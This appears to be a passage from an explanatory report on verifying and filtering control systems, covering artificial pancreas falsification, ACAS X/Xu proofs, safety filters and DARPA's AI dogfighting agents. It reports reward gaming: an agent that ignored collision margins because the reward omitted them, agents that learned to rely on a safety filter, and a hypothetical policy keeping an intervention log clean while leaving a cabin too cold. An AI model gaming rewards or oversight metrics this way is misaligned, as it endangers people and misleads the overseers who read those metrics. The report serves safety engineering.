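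### Searching for a bad night on an artificial pancreas

Engineers have used a related method on artificial pancreases, in which a program reads a glucose sensor and controls an insulin pump. Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues, in *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas*, tested a conventional overnight controller that calculates the dose with a fixed formula. One of their rules was that glucose must stay at or above 70 mg/dL from minute 100 to minute 700 of the night. The search turns this rule into a number, called the robustness:

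$$\rho=\min_{100\le t\le 700}\big(G(t)-70\big)$$

where $G(t)$ is the glucose level at minute $t$. If the lowest level is 82, $\rho$ is 12 and the controller has kept the rule. If it is 61, $\rho$ is −9 and the controller has broken it. The search changes the inputs to make $\rho$ as low as possible.

The simulation had nearly 130 inputs. Dinner could contain 50 to 150 grams of carbohydrate and a later snack up to 40 grams. The patient could take insulin up to 15 minutes early or late, and the sensor could be wrong by up to 20 mg/dL at every five-minute reading. Trying every combination of just two values per input would take about $10^{39}$ simulations, so the program has to use the results of earlier runs to choose which inputs to try next.

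Unlike adaptive stress testing, this method searches for the worst night regardless of how likely it is. In the worst case, the sensor might read 20 mg/dL too high all night. Independent random errors would almost never produce that pattern, but a badly calibrated sensor could produce it every night. Someone who knows the sensor therefore has to decide whether the failure matters.

In *Model-based falsification of an artificial pancreas control system*, Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues (2017) applied the method to the actual software of an overnight controller that was then in phase II clinical trials. They found violations in simulation and proposed changes to the software. For a related system that stops the pump when it predicts low glucose, *In Silico Functional Verification of Artificial Pancreas Control Algorithms* reports two violations: the pump resumed insulin while glucose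 was still low, and it stopped insulin while glucose was high.

A simulated patient may respond differently from a real one. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good control in simulation does not guarantee good control in people. Kumar (2016), in *Formal verification of Artificial Pancreas*, avoided part of this problem by feeding a controller arbitrary glucose curves instead of a patient model's output, and also found violations. This method tests whether the controller reacts correctly to a reading, but cannot show what its doses would do to the patient.

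### Few searches on learned controllers

All these glucose controllers were conventional. There appears to be no published search of this kind on a glucose controller trained by reinforcement learning, and recent tests of such controllers use other methods. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) gave its simulated patients the same four meals at the same times every day, with fixed random seeds. This makes comparisons between controllers fair, but the tests would never include a dangerous combination of a late dinner and a faulty sensor. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds random errors to meals and doses but assumes that patients always follow the advice.

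Companies rarely publish their internal tests, so it is unclear whether developers of learned ventilator, plant or flight controllers have run such searches. Related work covers other equipment. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of part of a commercial flight computer that was still in development. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the method for ship systems whose internal workings the tester cannot see.

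### Failures that the tester did not define

A search finds only the kind of failure its tester has defined. If the tester takes that definition from the controller's reward, the search will miss whatever the reward leaves out. For example, the cabin thermostat is rewarded only for saving energy, so a tester might define failure as a day of high energy use. The search would then report those days but not frozen pipes.

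The ACAS X search had a milder version of this problem. It defined failure as a near mid-air collision, which is also the event that the system's cost function penalises most. A search for near mid-air collisions misses other problems, such as livelock between drones and injuries from abrupt manoeuvres.

The remedy is to define failure by something other than the reward. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a controller to save money on insulin. A search for expensive days would have looked for cases where it gave too much insulin, but the danger was that it gave too little. A clinician's rule limiting the time with glucose above 180 mg/dL could have revealed the problem with the policy on an ordinary day, perhaps without any search.

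Such a rule has to describe the harm accurately. "Never below 70" does not distinguish a five-minute dip from a three-hour low. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) provides a notation for limits on total time, which could express a rule such as "no more than 15 minutes below 70 in any three hours". *SENTIL* (2026) describes a tool that automatically checks written glucose requirements while a simulation runs.

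Test situations can also come from accident reports. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou and Ren, 2022) describes a simulator that reproduces faults from real recalls and from adverse events reported to the US Food and Drug Administration. These faults can certainly happen, but the reports cannot include a danger that only a new kind of controller would create.

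Engineers can also start from the physical causes of failure. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) lists these causes for a learned driving controller, regardless of how it was trained, and gives a measurement and an unsafe action for each. The researchers also ran a full grid of 1,152 trials to check what their faster search had found. A full grid is practical only with few inputs, but running one on a small version of a problem can at least show whether a search misses known failures.

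A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret unless we know what it covered. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that generated tests give little assurance unless the testers can also show that the tests covered known failures and dangerous combinations of conditions. It recommends recording the circumstances of each failure and using them to improve the specification. The ACAS X reviewers had done something similar with repeated reversals. A person had to recognise the first case as a failure before a program could look for more.

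## Mathematical proof that a controller stays safe

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds in every case the assumptions allow. It can therefore show that no failures remain in those cases, which a search for failures cannot do however long it runs.

A proof about a collision avoidance system needs a model of how aircraft move, a precisely stated property to prove, and assumptions about the pilot and the other aircraft. The property is usually that there is never a near mid-air collision, meaning that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. If a real flight breaks one of the assumptions, the proof does not cover that flight.

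### Working out a safe region

Suppose two aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same altitude, closing at 800 feet per second. The system orders one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared, about a quarter of gravity, until the aircraft reaches that rate. From then on, the height gained after $t$ seconds is

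$$h(t)=v_f\,t-\frac{(v_f-v_0)^2}{2a}$$

where $v_0$ is the vertical speed at the start (here 0), $v_f$ is the ordered speed and $a$ is the acceleration. The fraction comes to 39 feet, the height lost because the climb starts gradually. The aircraft is more than 100 feet higher once $25t-39$ exceeds 100, which takes about 5.6 seconds. In that time the aircraft close by about 4,450 feet, and they must still be 500 feet apart at the end. The order therefore works if they start more than about 4,950 feet apart. The starting positions from which an order works are its safe region.

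The region depends heavily on what the pilot might do, because the proof must cover the worst behaviour that its assumptions permit. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, the aircraft must start about 8,950 feet apart. If the pilot might descend during those five seconds, accelerating at a third of gravity, the distance rises to about 24,300 feet.

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues derived safe regions for the climb and descend orders of ACAS X. They left speeds, delays and accelerations as symbols, so the same proof works for any values. They modelled the encounter as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with sudden changes such as a new order, and checked the proof with the theorem prover KeYmaera.

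They described each region in two ways and proved that the two descriptions are equivalent. The first states that the aircraft stay apart at every future moment, which is convenient for a proof. The second is a short set of inequalities about present positions and speeds, which a computer can check quickly.

The proofs assume perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. They also assume that the pilot who receives the order does not turn, starts to obey within a set delay and accelerates at no less than a set rate.

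### Comparing the regions with the ACAS X table

Jeannin and colleagues then compared their safe regions with the score table of a development version of ACAS X. The table holds values only at a grid of points. For each of 648.6 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous orders, they checked whether the order with the best score was provably safe. Each check is simple arithmetic because the safe region already accounts for the rest of the encounter.

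They counted a point as a counterexample if another order was provably safe but the table's choice was not. With a three-second pilot delay, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3 percent of the points. The other 97.7 percent included points where no order was provably safe.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, repeated the comparison with 16 sets of assumptions about the pilot and found between 14.8 and 15.5 billion counterexamples. They explained that this check covered only the roughly 196 billion points where no order was already in force, so the counterexamples make up nearly 8 percent of the points checked. Neither percentage is a failure rate in flight, because the table's points do not reflect how often each situation occurs.

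Many counterexamples were also harmless, because the first proofs assumed that the pilot would follow an order forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse it later. When the researchers also counted an order as safe if a later one could still correct it, 32 million to 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on what they assumed about the pilot.

In one counterexample from the first comparison, the table's order can create a collision risk. An aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. An intruder 600 feet above it is descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and they will pass after 20 seconds. If both keep their vertical speeds, they cross in altitude before they pass and are then about 560 feet apart vertically. The table's order is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the aircraft gains about 68 more feet while the intruder descends 500, so they pass about 32 feet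 apart vertically unless a later order changes their paths.

The ACAS X developers inspected the table after a similar counterexample and traced it mainly to an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which they began to improve. This was a fault in the model rather than the cost function. The 2016 paper reports that the developers had independently found the same behaviour in simulation. Both the proof team and the developers found it before ACAS X entered service. The proof team also turned counterexamples into test encounters for the developers.

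The comparison tested the table thoroughly but did not prove it safe, because ACAS X interpolates between grid points. Suppose orders A, B and C cost 0, 10 and 4 at one point and 10, 0 and 4 at the next. A is best at the first point and B at the second, but halfway between them A and B both cost 5 and C still costs 4, so the system chooses C. Checking only the two grid points would not reveal this choice. The comparison also left out the online costs that ACAS X adds during flight.

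### When the other aircraft manoeuvres

The straight-line assumption fails when an intruder climbs or turns. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) removed part of this assumption in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. The proof has to cover the intruder's worst moves, even if its pilot is confused rather than hostile.

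No strategy can escape an intruder that is more manoeuvrable in every respect, so the proof assumes a limit on the intruder's vertical acceleration. Suppose that limit is 4 feet per second squared and the safe region requires the pilot to accelerate at 8. A pilot who accelerates at 12 instead will accelerate at 8 or more relative to the intruder, even if the intruder accelerates in the same direction at its limit. The original safe region therefore still applies if the aircraft can accelerate at 12.

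This guarantee is weaker than the earlier one. Cleaveland and colleagues proved that the pilot always has a way to avoid the collision, but not that every pilot who obeys the order will do so. ACAS X assumes that pilots respond to a first order by accelerating at a quarter of gravity or more, and a pilot who accelerates no harder than that might not outmanoeuvre the intruder.

The added realism also made the proofs longer. The simplest model needed 163 proof steps, which a computer checked in 18 seconds. The model that allowed both later corrections and vertical manoeuvres needed 2,782 steps, which took 23 minutes to check. A separate proof covers an intruder that changes the horizontal closing speed, but Cleaveland and colleagues left combining it with later corrections for future work.

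### Checking a neural network with Reluplex

The drone variant, ACAS Xu, used a table of turn orders that took up more than 2 gigabytes, which might be too much for certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, and together they took up less than 3 megabytes. These networks were research prototypes, so faults in them are not evidence of faults in equipment on sale.

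Each network takes five inputs, including the distance to the intruder and the two speeds, and scores five actions. The actions are strong or weak turns to the left or right, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary. The system chooses the action with the lowest score.

A network can make mistakes on inputs that lie between its training examples, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that checks whole ranges of inputs at once. The method uses the fact that each of a network's 300 internal units computes $\max(0,x)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

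A tiny network with two such units shows the idea. Its output is

$$y=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$$

and the claim is that $y$ never exceeds 2 when $x$ is between −2 and 2. If $x$ is positive, only the first unit is active and $y=x$. If $x$ is negative, only the second is active and $y=-x$. Both cases are straight lines, so checking their ends proves the claim for every value in between.

With 300 units there could be $2^{300}$ cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It searches for an input that would break the property, and at first lets some units have outputs that do not match their inputs. It then repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only if repeated repairs fail. If the search rules out every case, the property holds for the whole range. Otherwise, the search produces an input that breaks it.

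The table shows the results for ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a set value | Held for 41 networks; no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst action | Held for 1 network; failed for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Held for all 42 networks tested |
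| Advice is consistent in a particular region (four properties) | Held for the one network tested on each |
| With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested |
| With large vertical separation after a weak left turn, the network advises another or "clear of conflict" | Failed for the one network tested |

The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is already far away. The property was stricter than necessary, and someone who understood the system had to recognise this.

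The last failure was a real fault, because the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues reported that retraining would address it. They also warned that their program used rounded arithmetic, so its results were not as certain as a proof.

### Correct answers that still end in a collision

A network can respond correctly when an intruder is directly ahead and still cause a collision, because it may turn the aircraft too late or change its command a second later. To rule this out, researchers have to follow the whole loop, in which each command moves the aircraft and the new position determines the next command.

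Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the closed loop for the same 45 networks. They made the controller's task as easy as possible by assuming perfect sensors, an instant response to its commands, and an intruder that flew in a straight line at constant speed.

The researchers worked backwards from near mid-air collisions. They divided all possible near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 groups and calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. To make the number of cases finite, they rounded each earlier position, heading and speed to a grid, then ran the network to see whether it would have given the order that led to the near mid-air collision. If it would, they went back another second. A path that reached the edge of the system's range, about 60,760 feet, was a complete route from a legitimate start to a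 near mid-air collision. If every path ended before reaching that edge, the rounded system was safe.

The program usually found a collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed examples on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. The aircraft had barely moved relative to each other, but the network received a very different number. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. If they are right, the fault lies in how the designers represented the angle, and a better cost function would not fix it.

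Random simulation also found some of the collisions, an average of 17 per 1.5 million encounters at the same altitude. But in 150 million such simulations, no collision involved a drone flying faster than about 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. An engineer who relied on simulation might have concluded that only slow drones were at risk.

Bak and Tran proved the controller safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and applies to the version with rounded inputs, not the original networks. It also checks for a collision only once a second. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found another collision.

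Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used a closed-loop check to prove that networks inspired by ACAS X were safe if the aircraft's movements stayed within certain bounds. When they relaxed the bounds, they found potentially unsafe encounters. One of their remedies was to change the reward by reducing the penalty for giving an order, so that the system acted sooner.

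### Longer proofs and faster tools

Checks of single answers are now routine enough to be a standard test. The ACAS Xu properties are part of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), which gave each program 116 seconds per case. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

Closed-loop proofs remain harder. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, explains that many tools calculate, step by step, every state the system could reach. Each step adds a small approximation error, and the errors accumulate until the result is useless, so these tools can guarantee safety only for a limited time. *Closing the Loop* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to a split between methods. Some tools analyse the network well but treat the physical motion separately, while others analyse both together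 but cannot use the best techniques for networks. The paper tries to combine both strengths in one tool.

Another approach avoids the time limit. Researchers first prove that a set of permitted actions keeps the system safe indefinitely, as Jeannin and colleagues did with their safe regions. They then check that the network always chooses a permitted action. This second step again checks only single outputs, but it is enough to show that the system stays safe under the network's control, because the first proof already covers how the system moves over time.

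*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applied this method to a network that gives climb and descend orders. It found an unsafe case in which the network ordered a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute and then reversed it to a descent at the same rate.

Engineers also need to keep a proof valid when they rewrite a model. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the ACAS X safe regions as a test case. Once a tool has proved that two descriptions of a region are related in the required way, engineers can transfer the safety proof from one to the other with little extra work.

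### Turning a requirement into a property

A proof covers only the property that someone has written down, and ordinary requirements are rarely precise enough to prove. In *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015), Brat, Bushnell and colleagues worked with a conventional autopilot in a NASA simulation of a twin-engine airliner. They started with 88 requirements and derived 20 properties to verify, but they could not formalise three of these because the simulation lacked the parts involved.

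One requirement was that the guidance system "shall be capable of climbing at a defined rate", limited by engine performance. This could mean that the system must always respond to a command to climb, but may climb more slowly if the engines are too weak, or that it may ignore a command beyond the engines' capability. The team needed an aerospace engineer's help to choose between these readings. They then proved that the controller sends a command in the right direction. The proof assumed that the aircraft would climb in response. Experts confirmed this assumption, but it was not proved.

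Proof faces a more basic difficulty in medicine, because no equations predict a sepsis patient's response as reliably as the laws of motion predict an aircraft's climb. A hospital could prove that a policy never changes a vasopressor dose by more than a set amount, since that depends only on the policy's output, but it could not prove in the same way that the patient's blood pressure will stay safe. A proof that relied on the AI Clinician's transition model, for example, would include the model's errors, such as patients who go home while still on a vasopressor.

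### Certifying a learned component

For the ACAS Xu networks, designers can use the original table as the specification. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes comparing the network with the table before flight and storing the correct entry wherever they disagree. In flight, the system looks for a stored correction first and uses the network only if it finds none. This reproduces the table's decisions exactly and uses less memory than the full table.

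Earlier work on safety nets organised the evidence for such a system into a certification argument. It matched the test results and proofs to the objectives of AS6983, an aviation standard for machine learning that had not yet been published as of August 2026.

A controller that matches the table is still unsafe if the table is unsafe. A perfect copy of the ACAS X version that Jeannin and colleagues checked would have reproduced its "do not climb" order. The method also requires a finished policy to copy. A controller that learned its policy by trial and error has no table of correct answers, so its developers would need another specification, such as a proved safe region.

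## Safety filters that override a controller during operation

Engineers can also use a safe region while a controller is running, even if nobody has proved that the controller will stay inside it. A run-time safety filter checks each action before it reaches the equipment and replaces any that would take the system out of the region. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual structure. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, proposes an action, and a monitor predicts the result. If the predicted result is unsafe, a simpler, trusted controller takes over. The safety argument then depends on the monitor and the simpler controller, so nobody has to verify the neural network.

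F-16 fighters already carry a filter of this kind for human pilots, called automatic collision avoidance. It monitors the terrain and the flight path, and if it predicts a crash into the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*). Air & Space Forces Magazine reports in *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the system has saved lives.

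### Switching to a backup

Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at its top speed of 20 metres per second, and its backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. A simple monitor might predict the drone's path one second ahead and switch to the backup controller if that path hits the wall. It would switch 20 metres from the wall, but the drone needs 40 metres to stop and would hit the wall at about 14 metres per second.

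Miller and colleagues warn that this popular design has exactly that flaw. The monitor should instead hand over before the system leaves its recoverable set, the states from which the backup can still keep it safe. For the drone, these are the states with

$$d\ge\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed and $a$ the braking rate. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, it lets the drone continue at 43 metres, because 41 will remain at the next check. At 41 metres it brakes, because waiting would leave only 39.

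Few real systems have such a simple formula. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative. The monitor simulates the proposed action followed by the backup's response, and accepts the action only if the entire simulated trajectory is safe. This is often easier to set up but requires more computation during operation.

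Switching at the edge of the recoverable set is safe if the model is right, but it can be overcautious. The drone's own controller might have been about to turn away from the wall, which a backup that only brakes cannot do. Miller and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find switching rules that interfere less. In most of their simulated scenarios, the untrusted controller ran the system more of the time than under existing rules.

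### Shielding

A shield removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses. To build one, a computer marks every state that counts as a crash. It then marks every state in which all the available actions could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. In the unmarked states, the shield permits only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

In a small example, the drone moves on a grid. At each step it can reduce its speed by one square per step, keep it the same or increase it by one, and then it moves. It crashes if it reaches the wall.

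- With two squares left and a speed of 3, it can slow only to 2 and crashes at once, so the computer marks this state in the first round.
- With three squares left and a speed of 3, it can slow to 2, but it will then have one square left and crash on the next move. The computer marks this state in the second round.
- With five squares left and a speed of 2, speeding up leads to the first state in this list. The shield removes that action and leaves the other two.

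The cooling plant controllers discarded settings in a similar way, but they predicted only 15 minutes ahead. A shield accounts for everything that can follow, so it needs a model of the whole system, and Miller and colleagues note that the calculation can take a lot of computation. They add that a shield fitted after training may keep the policy from reaching the best possible reward, and must stay in place during operation.

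### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe set. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ of the state that is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter permits an action only if

$$\dot h(x)\ge-\alpha\,h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ would change under that action and $\alpha$ is a positive number. Far from the edge, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. At the edge it is zero and may not fall at all. If the proposed action breaks the rule, the filter sends the closest action that satisfies it.

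For the drone, let $h$ be the distance to the wall in metres, and suppose the controller sets the speed $v$ directly. The distance shrinks at rate $v$, so the rule becomes $v\le\alpha h$. With $\alpha=0.25$ per second, the drone may fly at up to 20 metres per second when it is 80 metres away, 10 at 40 metres, and 2.5 at 10 metres. A proposed speed of 8 metres per second passes unchanged at 40 metres, but at 10 metres the filter cuts it to 2.5.

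The value of $\alpha$ has to match how hard the drone can brake. With $\alpha=1$, the filter would allow the drone to fly at 20 metres per second when it is 20 metres from the wall, half the distance it needs to stop. With $\alpha=0.25$, the drone never has to brake harder than $0.25\times20=5$ metres per second squared, which it can just manage. But it starts to slow down 80 metres from the wall, whereas with the backup switch it starts at about 40.

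Researchers have added barrier filters to learned controllers. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes such a filter in a simulation of VISTA, a modified F-16 that serves as a US Air Force test aircraft. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) reports tests on real quadrotors that imitated the motion of spacecraft.

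### Barrier functions on the VISTA F-16

Singletary and colleagues flew a related filter on the real VISTA in September 2024, with the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. They completed 14 test points in five flights and believe theirs was the first filter based on barrier functions to fly on a full-sized fixed-wing aircraft. The filter supervised a human pilot rather than a learned controller, and the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits.

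The filter repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. Here $h$ is the smallest safety margin along that simulated course. The filter then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how close to a limit the aircraft must be before the filter takes much control. When the margin is large, $\lambda$ is nearly zero and the pilot flies normally, but it rises to 1 when no margin is left, giving the backup full control. If the pilot pushes the nose down with a command of 0.5 g, the backup commands 1.5 g and $\lambda$ is 0.6, the aircraft receives a command of 1.1 g. Singletary and colleagues blended the commands because calculating the closest safe action becomes too slow with a detailed aircraft model.

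| Limit | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the pilot | 0.2 to 4 g | Exceeded by fractions of a g |
| Altitude | 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Held, with mild bouncing near the limits |
| Geofence | A boundary the aircraft must not cross | Held |
| Combinations of these | | Altitude and boundary held; slight excesses in g |

The g-force exceeded its limit because the filter restricted only the command, and the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model assumed. The bouncing came from control switching rapidly between the pilot and the backup. A more forceful filter would have reduced the bouncing, but Singletary and colleagues wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limits.

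In one combined test the filter intervened twice, about 80 seconds apart, and in a ten-minute test it intervened repeatedly. Singletary and colleagues do not give a total, which would mean little because the pilot was provoking the interventions. They used pilots' comments on how the filter felt to tune the backup turn, but they do not quote the pilots.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, but some tests caused rapid losses of speed. None of the limits covered these losses, and the filter's model left out changes in airspeed. They suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. Singletary runs a company that develops safety technology for robots, so an independent repeat of the tests would be valuable.

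### A simulated contest without training rules

Learned controllers had flown the same aircraft earlier, in the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme began with a simulated contest, which *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes. Eight teams entered learned or programmed controllers, called agents, in fights between virtual F-16s. In the final event in August 2020, the winning agent, from the company Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. DeMay and colleagues attribute its success to accurate head-on gun attacks.

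In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) describe the simulator's reward, which counted only damage to the opponent. An agent did more damage at closer range, down to 500 feet, and none below that. Passing closer than 500 feet therefore earned no reward but brought no penalty. The only safety rule they describe was a minimum altitude of 1,000 feet, and an aircraft that went below it lost.

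*Round One* (Center for Public Integrity, 2020) reports that Heron's agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, though pilots in training normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on. The rule prevents accidents and keeps pilots from flying into debris. Justin Mock, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school who co-hosted the event, called the agent's aim "superhuman" but said the contest was still far from real F-16 training, partly because the agent had perfect information about both aircraft (Aviation Today, 2020).

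The contest's reward counted damage but not the danger of collision. Observers could see the agent's close passes without anyone being in danger, because the contest took place in a simulator. Heron may have trained its agent on a different reward, as Pope and colleagues did for theirs, so the contest's score is a likely but not certain explanation for the close passes.

Pope and colleagues, whose team came second, had experts watch recordings of their agents and revised the rewards until the behaviour looked right. They added a penalty for flying too low. One of their three basic policies also had a penalty for getting too close to an aircraft ahead, but this was meant to stop the agent from overshooting. DeMay and colleagues warn that adding such terms to a reward often encourages unintended behaviour.

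Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the early simulations also had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading it. The team added such rules before any agent flew a real aircraft.

### Learned agents in the X-62A

The team also had to teach the agents the rules that keep pilots a safe distance apart, which the agent that won in the simulator had not yet learned, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which had built the contest's simulator, then wrote the software that connects the agents to VISTA (now the X-62A). APL states that its engineers put training rules and safety protocols into this software and monitored them before flights. The team sometimes revised flight software within a day, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting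 in real jet* (2024).

These accounts do not explain whether the rules limited the agents' commands, added penalties to the reward, or both. An agent can accept a penalty in exchange for a better position.

Agents from four organisations first flew the X-62A in December 2022, against simulated opponents and with a safety pilot aboard. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems, but some differences between the flights and the simulations. In September 2023 an agent flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose encounters. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots could switch the agent off but never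 had to during these fights.

The school's commandant, James Valpiani, said the agents broke none of the training rules in the test campaign, The Debrief reports. This is encouraging, since an agent in the same programme had ignored such rules three years earlier. But the campaign was small. Kohler counts 21 test flights in total, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 before the fights began. Even with no violations in 21 similar flights, the true rate could be as high as 13 percent per flight, at the 95 percent confidence level. These flights were not similar, because the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the campaign.

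The War Zone reports that the other F-16 sent its position and movements to the agents over a data link, which a real opponent would not do. A filter that prevents collisions needs the same information, and would need larger safety margins if it relied on the aircraft's own sensors.

### Agents that come to depend on the filter

Engineers can also run a filter during training, so that the agent never crashes while it learns. To test how this affects the agent, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents in simulation to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. They used several kinds of filter and ten random starting points for each set-up, then tested each trained agent with the filter on and off.

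The table shows the average success rates for one learning algorithm and one filter, which switched to a backup.

| Task | Penalty for triggering the filter | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
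| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Agents can become dependent on a safety filter because of how training assigns credit. If an agent approaches the dock too fast, the filter slows the spacecraft, it docks safely, and the agent receives the full reward. The training record pairs that reward with the agent's own unsafe command, so the agent learns that the command works.

Penalizing an agent for each intervention makes it less likely to become dependent on the filter but does not rule it out. In the docking tasks, the penalty was 0.001 per step and the reward for docking was 1, so an agent could trigger the filter 500 times and lose only half that reward. Hamilton and colleagues did not test other penalty sizes. Chance also played a large part, since some agents became dependent and others with the same set-up did not.

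The agents that performed best without a filter were generally those that had trained without one and were penalized for breaking a limit. Training this way is fine in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. When training itself has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a filter and penalizing the agent when the filter intervenes. Filters that switched to a backup at a precisely defined boundary caused the fewest problems, probably because they let the agent explore freely until it reached that boundary.

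Other results are more favourable to training with a filter. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that controllers did worse on three tasks when the researchers removed the filter and its penalty. They removed the two together, so it is unclear which had helped.

An agent's dependence on the filter may not matter while the filter works. If the filter fails, or its model is wrong about some situation, a dependent agent is more dangerous than one that learned to stay safe unaided. Developers can easily measure this dependence by switching the filter off in the simulator before deploying the agent.

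### What interventions reveal about the reward

A filter can prevent a harm without anyone learning that the reward is wrong. Suppose the cabin thermostat, whose reward penalizes only energy use, gets a filter that turns the heater on whenever the temperature would fall below 5 °C. The pipes don't freeze, but the policy still never turns the heater on, and the cabin stays close to 5 °C all winter. Anyone who checked only the pipes would think the controller was working well, but the filter's log would show that the filter triggered all the heating.

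The designers should therefore receive the filter's log, which should record for each intervention the state, the proposed action, the action the filter sent instead, and the limit involved. The ACE accounts do not include how often safety software overrode an agent, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agents had learned the training rules or the software had enforced them.

A filter may intervene even when the reward is sound, because a limit is too strict, as some were at the cooling plants, or a sensor is wrong. Designers can test the reward by running the proposed action and the filter's replacement in a trusted simulator and scoring both with the training reward. If the unsafe action scores higher, as not heating does in the cabin, they need to change the reward. If the safe action scores higher, the reward's ranking is correct and the fault probably lies in the training, the data or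 the controller's model.

Training the agent to trigger the filter less often is not a substitute for this diagnosis, because the number of interventions is itself a proxy. A policy could keep the log free of interventions by holding the cabin at 5.1 °C, which is too cold to live in.

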